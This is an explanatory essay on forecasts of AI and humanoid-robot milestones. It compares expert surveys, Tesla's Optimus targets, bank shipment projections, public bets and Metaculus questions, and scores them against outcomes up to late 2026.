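Averaging the experts' probability curves is slightly different from taking the median answer. If half the respondents were certain of 2030 and the other half were certain of 2080, the average curve would jump to 50% in 2030 and stay there for fifty years. Reporting only 2030 would leave out the half who expected 2080. The actual answers are less extreme but still widely spread.

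### Dates for laundry, novels and theorems

The table gives the dates for comparable physical and creative milestones. The 2016 dates come from Grace and colleagues. The 2022 dates come mainly from *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article by the writer Scott Alexander that compares the first two rounds. The 2023 dates come from the report on that round, except those for the song and the bestseller, which come from Gizmodo and AI Impacts.

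| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier |
| Build any LEGO set from its instructions | 2024 | 2027 | 2033 or earlier |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 2028 | 2032 | 2033 or earlier |
| Install the wiring in a new house | Not asked | Not asked | 2040 |
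| Do a surgeon's whole job | 2053 | Later than 2053 | Later than 2053 |
| Compose and record a song good enough for the US top 40 | 2027 | 2029 | Before 2030 |
| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | 2049 | 2032 | About 2030 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | 2037 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 |

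The 2022 column needs some care because Alexander evidently calculated his dates differently. His figures for 2016 differ from the published ones by up to nine years. Many of his 2022 dates fall exactly five or ten years after the survey, which suggests that he used the median answer and that people answered in round numbers. AI Impacts, using its own method, found that the expected wait for a bestseller more than halved between 2022 and 2023, which implies a 2022 date of 2036 or later, not the column's 2032. The same difference in method probably explains the apparent delay in the theorem date from 2037 to 2045.

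Comparisons that keep to one method are safer. In Alexander's figures, these dates moved as follows between 2016 and 2022:

- the 5 km race moved six years later, laundry five and a half, the top-40 song three and LEGO one;
- the bestseller moved 14 years earlier;
- matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, moved 24 years earlier;
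- publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier.

Despite six years of robotics research, respondents in 2022 expected laundry and the race to be about as many years away as in the 2016 survey. Over the same period, estimates for novels and mathematics fell by decades. The pop song was an exception to this pattern, as its expected date also moved a little later.

Grace and colleagues compared the average waits that respondents forecast in 2022 and 2023, after trimming extreme answers and including only people who had named a year for each probability. The waits for a bestseller and a machine surgeon each fell by about six years, and the wait for the race fell by three and a half. The waits for laundry, LEGO and publishable theorems hardly changed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which gave everyone direct evidence that machines could write, but little evidence about whether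 they could fold laundry. This suggests that respondents revised their forecasts for sensible reasons.

The experts surveyed in 2023 did not foresee how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, final version 2025) notes that they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it reached either of the two research milestones in mathematics. They also expected a robot to wire a new house ten years before an AI system solved a famous open problem. Moravec's paradox would suggest the opposite order, as did Erdil a year after the survey, placing abstract mathematics early and skilled manual trades late.

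Answers to another question show the same tendency. The organisers asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last for machines to take over. In 2023 computing and mathematical jobs received the most suggestions, with 91, followed by jobs in the sciences with 77. Healthcare and management came next, and then the arts, entertainment and related work with 39. No manual trade was in the top five. AI researchers may have good reasons to think their own kind of work is unusually hard, but like people in any job, they know its difficulties better than those of other jobs.

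AI Impacts also ran a 2024 round. In July 2025, Grace wrote in reply to a forum question that the results should be out soon (AlexChalk, 2025). By the end of October 2025, the AI Impacts blog had published a reanalysis of the 2023 data and a guide to the survey's methods, but no 2024 results. A separate team surveyed AI researchers in 2019, but reworded so many questions that AI Impacts considers much of the data not directly comparable.

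### How the wording changes the date

The surveys used two versions of each question about dates. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities and estimated the years ("by what year is there a 50% chance?"), while the other half were given fixed years and estimated the probabilities ("what is the chance within 20 years?"). Both sets of answers are points on the same curve of probability over time, so the two versions should lead to the same forecast.

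Forecasts in the 2023 survey varied with the form of the question. The organisers asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. People who supplied years gave it a 50% chance by 2040. Those who supplied probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied a 50% chance by 2057. The fixed-years form produced later dates in all three rounds of the survey. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Their published date of 2047 therefore depends partly on that choice, and few people in either group may have expected that date.

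Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts much more. The organisers asked some respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

| Round | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
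| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should become able to do every occupation at about the same time as they become able to do every task. Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations, without settling on one. People who answered about occupations had just considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them how much the work involves. They may have imagined employers actually replacing workers, although the question told them to think only about feasibility. Or they may have thought of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

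If the last explanation is right, many respondents who gave the earlier date were picturing a machine that thinks, writes and calculates, while those who gave the later date were picturing one that can also do plumbing. The 2047 figure would then be of very little use for forecasting general-purpose robots, even though its definition includes everything they would do. Nobody has tested this, for example by asking separately about desk tasks and manual tasks.

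Alexander thinks the inconsistencies have a simpler explanation, which is that most respondents had never considered these questions and made up an answer on the spot, as people often do in opinion polls. There is some support for this, since only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had given "a great deal" of thought to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. A change of ten years between two surveys may therefore mean nothing if they were worded differently, though it is better evidence that opinion has moved if the wording stayed the same.

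### Scoring the milestones

Levermore (2023) judged that machines had reached 10 of the 32 narrow milestones from 2016 by February 2023. Alexander, writing later that year, gave dates for when 11 of the 32 were reached. Nearly all the milestones on both lists were software tasks, such as transcribing speech, answering factual questions and playing poker. Neither list included any milestones in robotics or research mathematics.

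Alexander at first found the 2016 forecasts remarkably good. By his count, respondents had dated six milestones too early and six too late, the even split one would hope for from 50% dates. On his figures, they had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, and it did. He found only one milestone outside their 90% confidence range. They had been sure that a machine would have beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then.

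The 2022 forecasts did much worse on the same list. Nine milestones arrived earlier than respondents expected, and none arrived on time or late. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Some had already been reached when the survey was taken. The program Pluribus beat top professional poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents didn't expect a machine to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027.

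Respondents may have assumed that the organisers would not ask about something that had already happened, and so interpreted the question as requiring something more advanced. This would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. The 2022 respondents had predicted that those five would take between four and ten years. They also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

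Similar groups of experts did well in 2016 and badly in 2022. Alexander suspects this is because people choose a number of years that sounds right for the task's difficulty: about three for something easy, five to ten for something harder, and fifty for something very hard. Over those six years, the predicted date for the typical milestone on his list moved three years later, which is halfway between keeping the date fixed and keeping the number of years away fixed. People who habitually say "seven years" will look accurate when they happen to say it seven years before the event. Armstrong and Sotala found a similar habit among individual forecasters, who tended to say about twenty years.

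Several of the milestones in the table above can now be scored.

The 2016 survey's forecast of 2022 for laundry folding was more than four years too early. Robots can fold many common garments, but the milestone requires the speed and quality of a shop employee across ordinary clothing. It is unlikely that a laboratory could do this but has chosen not to, which would still count as "feasible". Companies are selling laundry-folding robots that still need remote help, and they would gain a lot by making them faster and more reliable.

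The 2016 survey's forecast of 2024 for LEGO assembly has also passed, apparently without a public demonstration of a robot that can build any set from its instructions. The lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence against feasibility in this case, since there is little money in building such a robot.

The 2016 respondents expected a machine to match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition around 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student scored 90. This was about 25 years earlier than the 2016 forecast, but close to the 2022 respondents' forecast of 2027.

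The 2023 forecast for a machine solving a famous open problem was 2050, but the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 24 years sooner, in November 2026. The milestone requires the machine to solve the problem "without more input from humans", so a grader would have to decide how much the mathematicians involved had contributed. Even with a generous allowance for their help, 2050 would not look like a good estimate.

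The milestone for publishable theorems requires a machine to come up with the theorems as well as prove them. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore not enough to meet it, because Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. Even so, the 2045 date forecast in 2023 already looks much too late.

Experts were therefore too optimistic about the first two physical milestones to come due and far too cautious about hard mathematics. Averaging over a whole list, as Alexander did in his first count, would cancel out these opposite errors and make the forecasts look accurate. The 2016 forecasts for the race and the pop song do not come due until 2027 or 2028.

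### Who counts as an expert on housework?

The people who dated the laundry milestone had published machine learning papers, but presumably few specialized in robot hands. In their report on the 2016 round, Grace and colleagues acknowledged that their sample might not represent robotics. They were somewhat reassured by Walsh's survey, in which robotics researchers gave a similar date for human-level machines. But the two groups could agree on that distant, general question and still disagree about when a robot will be able to fold laundry.

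In *The Future(s) of Unpaid Work*, Lehdonvirta and colleagues (2023) studied how experts' own lives might affect their forecasts. They asked 65 AI experts, 29 in Britain and 36 in Japan, to estimate how much of the time people now spend on each of 17 kinds of housework and care could be automated within ten years. The average estimate was 39%.

| Group of estimates | Average share of time automatable within ten years |
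|---|---|
| All 17 tasks | 39% |
| Housework | 44% |
| Care work | 28% |
| Grocery shopping, the highest | 59% |
| Physical childcare, the lowest | 21% |
| British experts, all tasks | 42% |
| Japanese experts, all tasks | 36% |

The difference between the countries is modest, and forecasts also differed by sex. In Britain, men were more optimistic than women about automating domestic work, while in Japan they were more pessimistic. Lehdonvirta and colleagues connect this to how little housework Japanese men do compared with Japanese women. With 65 people divided into four groups, each group is small, and this is only one of several possible explanations. Still, the result is a reason to ask who is on a panel before trusting its average, especially since about nine in ten of the machine learning researchers who answered in 2016 were men.

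The 39% forecast could come true in the early 2030s without general-purpose robots in homes, because it also counts time saved by other technology. Grocery shopping ranked highest, and a household can save most of the time it takes by ordering online and having a person deliver the food. A better washing machine would also count.

The low figure for childcare, only a fifth of the time spent washing and feeding children, may too reflect a belief that parents will not want robots to do this work, and not just doubt that robots will be capable of it. The experts were asked to judge what could be automated, but the AI Impacts surveys suggest that respondents do not always separate feasibility from adoption.

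### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. The institute regularly asks the same experts new questions, so it can build up a record for each of them. AI Impacts mostly recruited new people for each round of its survey, and only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016.

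The typical panelist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, so the event happened about 14 years before the deadline.

The panel thought the event more likely than not, and it happened. Under the squared-gap rule, a 60% forecast of something that occurs scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 for a 50% guess. But this score does not penalize the panel for expecting a much longer wait. Assessing the timing requires an estimate of the probability the panel would have given to a solution by November 2026.

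If the chance of a solution were the same in every year that the problems remained unsolved, the 60% chance by the end of 2040 works out to about 6% a year. That is about 8% over the roughly sixteen months between the panel's launch and the proof. Most panellists probably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, which would make the figure for 2026 lower still. As a forecast for 2026, 8% would score 0.85, close to the worst possible score of 1.

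This is evidence against the panel but does not refute the forecast, because an event with an 8% chance happens about once in twelve tries.

How strongly the proof counts against the panel's forecast depends on what other forecasters expected. If a rival had given a 50% chance of a solution by the end of 2026, the proof would have been about six times as probable under the rival's forecast as under the panel's. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now consider the rival's view about six times as likely to be the better one. That is a large shift from a single event, but it would take several more like it to make the panel's view untenable.

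In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems. The organisers note that the problems change, so later scores could be lower, but they conclude that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

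Two misses in the same direction are stronger evidence than one, but less than twice as strong. The same general-purpose models write code and do mathematics, so anyone who underestimated those models would tend to get both questions wrong. The eight surprises in the 2022 AI Impacts survey are not independent either, because a single product accounted for five of them.

The panel's best-known result about creative work is much harder to score. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The average expert gave a 28% chance to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

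Readers pointed out that the organisers had asked the experts a different question, namely what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain of moderate progress could still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism and changed its report, which now says the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

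Asking people to predict their colleagues' verdict lets the organisers score a vague scenario without writing an exact rule for it. But the answer does not measure the probability of a prize-worthy novel. The scenario also combines achievements in literature, software and medicine, and some could arrive without the others. If AI systems were curing diseases in 2030 but still writing mediocre fiction, panellists might well choose "rapid".

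LEAP's misses so far concern mathematics and programming, where experts expected slower progress than occurred. On laundry, the physical milestone with the clearest result, the 2016 respondents expected success too early. Moving every date earlier to correct for the experts' caution about software would therefore make the forecasts for household robots worse.

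## Company targets, bank projections, bets and forecasting platforms

Unlike survey respondents, people who build robots, invest in them or bet on them stand to gain or lose from a forecast. They may know more as a result, but they may also have reasons to name an early date. The carmaker Tesla has publicly given a long series of dates for a humanoid robot, and several have passed.

### Tesla's dates for Optimus

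Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, announced the robot now called Optimus in August 2021. The robot did not yet exist, and a person in a robot costume danced on stage instead (Deseret News, 2024).

| Date of statement | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | A prototype in 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 |
| September 2022 | Available to buyers in three to five years | Not on sale by December 2026 |
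| April 2024 | At work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024, deliveries to other companies from 2025 | Missed both |
| June 2024 | A thousand or more at work in Tesla's factories in 2025 | Missed |
| July 2024 | Useful robots inside Tesla in 2025, high production for other companies in 2026 | Missed the first, and Tesla no longer expects the second before late 2027 |
| April 2026 | Production in Fremont, California, from July, and useful work outside Tesla in 2027 | Production had begun by October. The rest is open |
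| October 2026 | Deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 | Open |
| December 2026 | A useful robot made at scale around the last quarter of 2027, and robots in homes in about a year | Open |

Tesla met its target for a prototype but has missed every target for useful work that has come due. In January 2026, Musk admitted to investors that no Optimus robots were doing useful work at Tesla, although the company had claimed in June 2024 that two were already doing factory tasks autonomously (Electrek, *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla*). He said in the same call that Optimus was still in research and development (heise online, *Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is not productive*). Two months later, Lichtenberg (2026) still wrote in Fortune that Optimus was "logging paid hours" in Tesla's factories (*More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by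 2060*).

Tesla's target date for delivering robots to other companies has slipped quickly. In April 2024 Musk expected deliveries to begin in 2025 (Morris, 2024), at most 20 months away. In October 2026 he expected them around the end of 2027, 14 months away. Thirty months of work had brought the date only six months closer. At that rate the remaining 14 months would take almost six years, until 2032. Two forecasts are weak evidence of a trend, and Tesla now has a production line that it lacked in 2024, so 2032 is only a rough guide to how much delay to allow for in the company's dates.

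*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has installed most of a line designed to build a million robots a year, although Musk thinks it will take at least another year to reach that rate. He told investors that the robot's AI, mechanical design and durability all needed work, and that it must not wear out after a month. The hand is the main difficulty, because its fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear. Lambert doubts Musk's claim that no rival is close, and considers XPeng and Boston Dynamics at least as far along.

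Even a steep rise in Tesla's robot output would not prove that the robots are useful, because most of them could still be in training. Tesla's cars collect driving data from their owners' journeys, but the company has no such fleet of robots, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practise tasks in an "Optimus Academy". The larger figure exceeds the number of humanoids that all companies shipped in the third quarter of 2026. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Tesla has so far published no figures for production, orders or sales.

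Musk's plans for homes also changed within weeks. In October he said outside deliveries would start with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial jobs. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that he told the meeting on 3 December that Optimus could reach homes in roughly a year. If both statements hold, the robot will enter homes almost as soon as it enters other companies' factories, although homes are much less orderly.

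### Dates from the rest of the robot industry

Other builders have named dates just as early. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that robots with human-level abilities would arrive that year. He did not say which abilities he meant or how to test them. With less than four weeks of the year left, no robot can do the range of manual work that a person can, so on any broad reading he will be wrong. In August the head of the German company Neura Robotics predicted that robots would take over every physical task, without exception, within two to five years, according to Tom's Guide's *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*. A single manual job still done by people in August 2031 would prove that forecast wrong.

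Industry opinion is less uniform than these statements suggest. At the Boao Forum, a conference held in China in March 2026, speakers put humanoids' arrival on the market at scale between two and ten years away. Caixin's *Bringing Humanoid Robots to Market* (2026) gives three of their dates:

- Wang Xiaogang, chairman of ACE Robotics, expected a tipping point by 2027, as the available robot data grew from 100,000 hours to 10 million.
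- Chen Jianyu, founder of the robot maker Robot Era, expected commercial viability in five to ten years. He thought robots were not yet reliable enough for industry and could not cope with a new home without prior training.
- Shao Hao, chief scientist of the phone maker Vivo's robotics laboratory, expected a breakthrough in ten years, because robot data is so complex that nobody can collect it cheaply in the necessary quantities.

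The speakers gave dates for different events (a tipping point, commercial viability and a breakthrough), so they may disagree less than it seems. Chen's answer is the most interesting because a founder who needs investors and customers has little to gain by telling them to wait until the 2030s.

Musk made his most ambitious forecast at a meeting of G20 ministers on 1 September 2026, when he said there would be "well over a billion humanoid robots" ten years later (Gomez, 2026, *Elon Musk says robots could outnumber humans*).

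### What AI laboratories promised

AI company leaders have also forecast when machines will gain creative abilities. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote that systems that could work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that could do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027.

The forecast about insights was correct, but its wording made it easy to satisfy. A month before the essay, Google DeepMind had announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a faster way to multiply certain small matrices, which was already a novel insight of a kind. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 would meet a much stricter standard. The robot forecast is too vague to be worth much. The laundry robots that fold napkins all day already do a task in the real world, as do robot vacuum cleaners, so Altman presumably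 meant something more general that he did not define.

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027, a window that is still open. AI has since proved unsolved theorems, but that doesn't establish Nobel-level ability in most fields or the ability to write extremely good novels. The system Amodei described has no body, although it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, so his forecast could come true even if robot hands remained as clumsy as they are now.

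AI lab leaders have missed dates too. In April 2024 Musk, who also ran the AI company xAI, guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. By then, AI could beat most people at many tasks but was still worse than ordinary office workers at others.

### How banks arrive at billions

Bank projections look more methodical than a chief executive's remark because they include unit numbers, prices and growth rates. They also cover a longer period, so almost none can be checked against results yet.

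Goldman Sachs projected in early 2024 that companies would ship more than 250,000 humanoids in 2030, almost all for industry, and 1.4 million in 2035. It had raised its estimate of the 2035 market from $6 billion to $38 billion in little over a year, partly because the cost of materials had fallen by 40%. Such a large revision in so little time suggests that its projections for the following decade are imprecise.

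Morgan Stanley expected nearly a billion humanoids to be in use by 2050, about 90% of them in industry and commerce. The bank had begun with the American labour market, judging which occupations on the government's list a humanoid could do. An estimate of this kind then works in stages:

1. Count the workers in the suitable occupations.
2. Compare the falling price of a robot with the workers' wages.
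3. Assume a curve for how quickly employers adopt the robots. Morgan Stanley's is slow until the mid-2030s and steep afterwards.
4. Convert the result into robots and dollars.

The first stage resembles Frey and Osborne's study of 702 occupations and depends just as heavily on judgements about what machines will be able to do.

Bank of America projects 3 billion humanoids by 2060, with 62% of them in homes. Lichtenberg reports that its analysts base this on ageing workforces, labour shortages, rising wages, high staff turnover and falling costs. The materials for a Chinese-made humanoid cost about $35,000 in 2025, and the bank expects them to cost less than $17,000 by 2030. It expects robots to spend years in warehouses and factories first. Lichtenberg calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story", much later than Musk's target of about one year.

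If a robot's materials cost $17,000 and it lasts five years, the materials cost about $9 a day. Even with assembly, repairs and profit added, that is far below a day's wage in any rich country, so employers would want enormous numbers of such robots if the robots could do the work. The size of the market therefore depends mainly on when robots become capable and reliable, which these models cannot predict from labour shortages and material costs.

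Dollar totals vary further because analysts often calculate a "total addressable market", the value of sales if every suitable customer bought. Morgan Stanley's figure for 2050 is $5 trillion. RBC Capital Markets gives $9 trillion for the same year, according to *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026).

### How many humanoids companies ship, and to whom

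Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots exist. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipments in 2025, while IDC (2026) counted more than 18,000. Estimates for the first half of 2026 differ more widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and more than 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance, which counted only Chinese companies.

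Counterpoint's series is the most convenient because it runs to the end of September. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* gives Counterpoint's figures as about 16,000 shipments in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months.

Given these numbers, companies would have to ship 52,000 in the last quarter to meet Bank of America's March 2026 projection of 90,000 shipments for the year. That is more than three times as many as in the third quarter. Unless the bank uses a much broader definition, its projection will be far too high. In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) projected more than 50,000, which requires only 12,000 in the last quarter and looks safe.

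Most of the robots are not doing the work the banks modelled. Counterpoint found that entertainment, performance, data production and research together accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance accounted for about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehousing 5%. Those shares imply that about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses. Some of the others went to centres that record training data for humanoids, so part of the demand comes from the industry's own efforts to develop the robots.

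Bank of America's report cited an earlier Counterpoint projection that warehousing, the car industry and other manufacturing would account for 72% of installations by 2027. These sectors received 18% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Installations and shipments may not be exactly comparable, but the industrial share would have to grow about fourfold in little more than a year to meet the projection. Theme parks, shops and public venues drove most of the growth in the third quarter.

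### The growth that a billion robots would need

Shipment totals make it possible to work out how fast the industry must grow to fulfil the largest forecasts. The calculation here assumes that companies ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, that shipments grow by the same factor every year, and that no robot ever wears out. It ignores the small number shipped before 2026. If *g* is the yearly growth factor and *n* is the number of years including 2026, the total number of robots is

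50,000 × (*g*ⁿ − 1) ÷ (*g* − 1).

Setting this equal to a billion gives the necessary growth. For the end of 2050, *n* is 25 and *g* is about 1.44, or growth of 44% a year. For the end of 2036, slightly later than Musk's deadline, *n* is 11 and *g* is about 2.56, or growth of 156% a year. Bank of America's forecast of 3 billion by 2060 requires slower growth than Morgan Stanley's near-billion by 2050, about 33% a year, because it allows an extra decade.

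The assumption about wear makes little difference. If every robot lasted only five years, the annual growth needed to have a billion in use in 2050 would rise from 44% to 45%, because a fast-growing industry makes most of its robots in the last few years. The definition of a humanoid used for the starting figure matters more. If only factory and warehouse robots count, and they are 18% of the 50,000, the starting figure is 9,000. Reaching a billion by 2050 would then take growth of about 55% a year, and reaching it by 2036 would take a tripling every year.

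A young industry can grow 44% in a year, and Counterpoint expects shipments to rise 210% in 2026. But the industry would have to sustain 44% growth for 24 years, and Brooks considered SpaceX's growth of 38% a year over eight years very high for a complex technology. With 44% annual growth, factories would make about 306 million humanoids in 2050. On Musk's path, they would make about 610 million in 2036, more than six times the world's current annual output of motor vehicles. Tesla's two planned lines, in Fremont and Texas, have a combined design capacity of 11 million a year, so making 610 million would take about 55 times that capacity.

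Nobody has to wait until 2036 to check this, because the paths separate early.

| Forecast or path | Humanoids shipped in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Steady growth to a billion by 2050 | 214,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | More than 250,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | 500,000 |
| IDC | More than 510,000 |
| Bank of America | 1.2 million |
| Steady growth to a billion by 2036 | 2.2 million |

GDN Online published the Smart Analytics figure. All four firms expect more shipments in 2030 than the slower path requires, so reaching a billion by 2050 depends on growth continuing for two decades after the easy early gains, rather than on beating their near-term forecasts. Musk's billion needs almost twice as many shipments in 2030 as the highest of the four forecasts. The industry could grow slowly at first and catch up later, but it would then need even faster growth in the 2030s, when each doubling means building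 more factories.

### Bets with written terms

A bet forces both sides to write down what would settle it. In 2022, after Musk said he would be surprised if artificial general intelligence had not arrived by 2029, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Marcus named five things that he thought AI would be unable to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
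- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters;
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- turn any mathematical proof written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would have won if AI managed three of the five, but he did not take up the offer.

The cooking task extends a test proposed by Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, in which a robot walks into a strange house and makes a cup of coffee. A robot that passed the cooking task would come close to the definition of a general-purpose robot, at least for one room, since it must find the utensils, judge whether the onions are done and handle objects as different as eggs and cast-iron pans. The task is now clearly the hardest of the five. But the other four need no body, so Musk could have won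 the bet without a robot that could cook. The result would have been weak evidence about general-purpose robots unless the judges reported each item separately.

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a second bet, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks do not include cooking. Three require exceptional creativity with little or no human involvement: writing Pulitzer-standard books, writing Oscar-standard screenplays, and making paradigm-shifting, Nobel-standard scientific discoveries. The others include understanding new films and novels, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and mastering an unfamiliar video game.

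Brundage can still win if AI fails two tasks, but even if it does all seven of the others, it must also succeed at one of the three creative ones. Discovery looks like his best chance after the year's results in mathematics, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and the judges would have to decide whether a proof counts as a scientific discovery and how much human involvement is "little". Because the work only has to meet a prize's "standard", no prize committee has to accept an entry from a machine, but the result depends partly on the judges' taste.

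### Metaculus and its model car

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, collects probabilities from its users and scores them when a question resolves. One of its best-known questions asks when someone will announce the first general AI system. A single system must satisfy four conditions:

1. It passes a two-hour Turing test, using text, images and sound, in which expert judges try to catch it out.
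2. Given suitable robotic hardware and instructions written for people, it assembles a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car.
3. It scores at least 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad set of examination questions.
4. It solves at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

The question resolves when the last of the four conditions is met. Leading models no longer have much difficulty with the examination and programming conditions, so the date now depends largely on the Turing test and the model car. Assembling the car is similar to the LEGO milestone in the AI Impacts surveys but harder, because a robot must align and fasten small parts without breaking them.

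In 2020, forecasters on the platform expected such a system in about fifty years. By the end of 2024 their median was around 2031, and by late 2025 it had moved back to about 2033. Most of the advances over that period were in software that writes, reasons and codes. Forecasters who brought the date forward by decades must have concluded either that the same methods would soon control robots or that a very capable AI would help engineers solve the remaining problems. Some may instead have answered the headline question and overlooked the Ferrari task. The median is consistent with all of these explanations, so it is weak evidence about robots even though the question's terms include one.

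Metaculus also has a question about manual jobs, *What will the percent change in people employed as laborers and movers*, on which 35 forecasters predicted how future American employment would compare with its 2025 level. They argue that renting robots would lower the cost of trying them and that military spending might speed up development, but that humanoids are not yet ready for mass deployment.

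Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, which covers 2027, 2030 and 2035, quotes three of the platform's professional forecasters. Ľuboš Saloky calls humanoids experimental because they are slow and expensive and use too much energy. Nathan Metzger thinks several companies will almost inevitably be selling competent general-purpose warehouse robots before 2030. Yann Riviere points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take a great many robots.

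A rough calculation illustrates Riviere's point. If shipments grow at a steady rate from 50,000 in 2026 to IDC's 510,000 in 2030, companies will have shipped about 1.1 million humanoids worldwide by the end of 2030. Even if every one went to an American warehouse and did the work of three people by running day and night, they would replace fewer than half of those 7 million workers. Metzger could therefore be right about the product in 2030 even if employment hardly changes. Employment could also fall without humanoids, since simpler machines such as Kiva's warehouse robots can replace workers.

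### Incentives and private knowledge

Early dates benefit the people who announce them. In September 2025 Musk wrote that about 80% of Tesla's value would eventually come from Optimus (Fortune, 2025), and in December 2026 he forecast that the robot would bring in a similar share of the company's revenue. Optimus currently brings in no revenue, and Tesla's net profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 43% lower than a year earlier. Investors who believe in Optimus have a reason to keep their shares through a bad year for Tesla's car business. Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, and banks do business with companies raising money. Sceptics have interests too. Brooks sells a different kind of robot, and Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting AI companies.

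A company's forecast can be right even if the company has an incentive to exaggerate. In 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for Musk that includes a million delivered robots among its goals, so he has a reason to ship robots as well as promise them. Builders can also point out that they see unreleased models, private test results and suppliers' contracts, whereas a survey respondent may be relying on published papers that are a year old.

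The record of AI laboratories partly supports this reply. Altman expected novel insights in 2026, and they came, while the experts surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 expected a famous mathematical problem to be solved in 2050. Researchers who have watched an unfinished model improve have direct evidence of what it will do a few months later. Private knowledge helped Tesla much less. Engineers cannot learn from a working prototype how a hand will hold up after a year of factory shifts. They have to wait until many hands have worked for a year. One company's engineers also cannot foresee every delay in a product with about 10,000 parts, most of them new.

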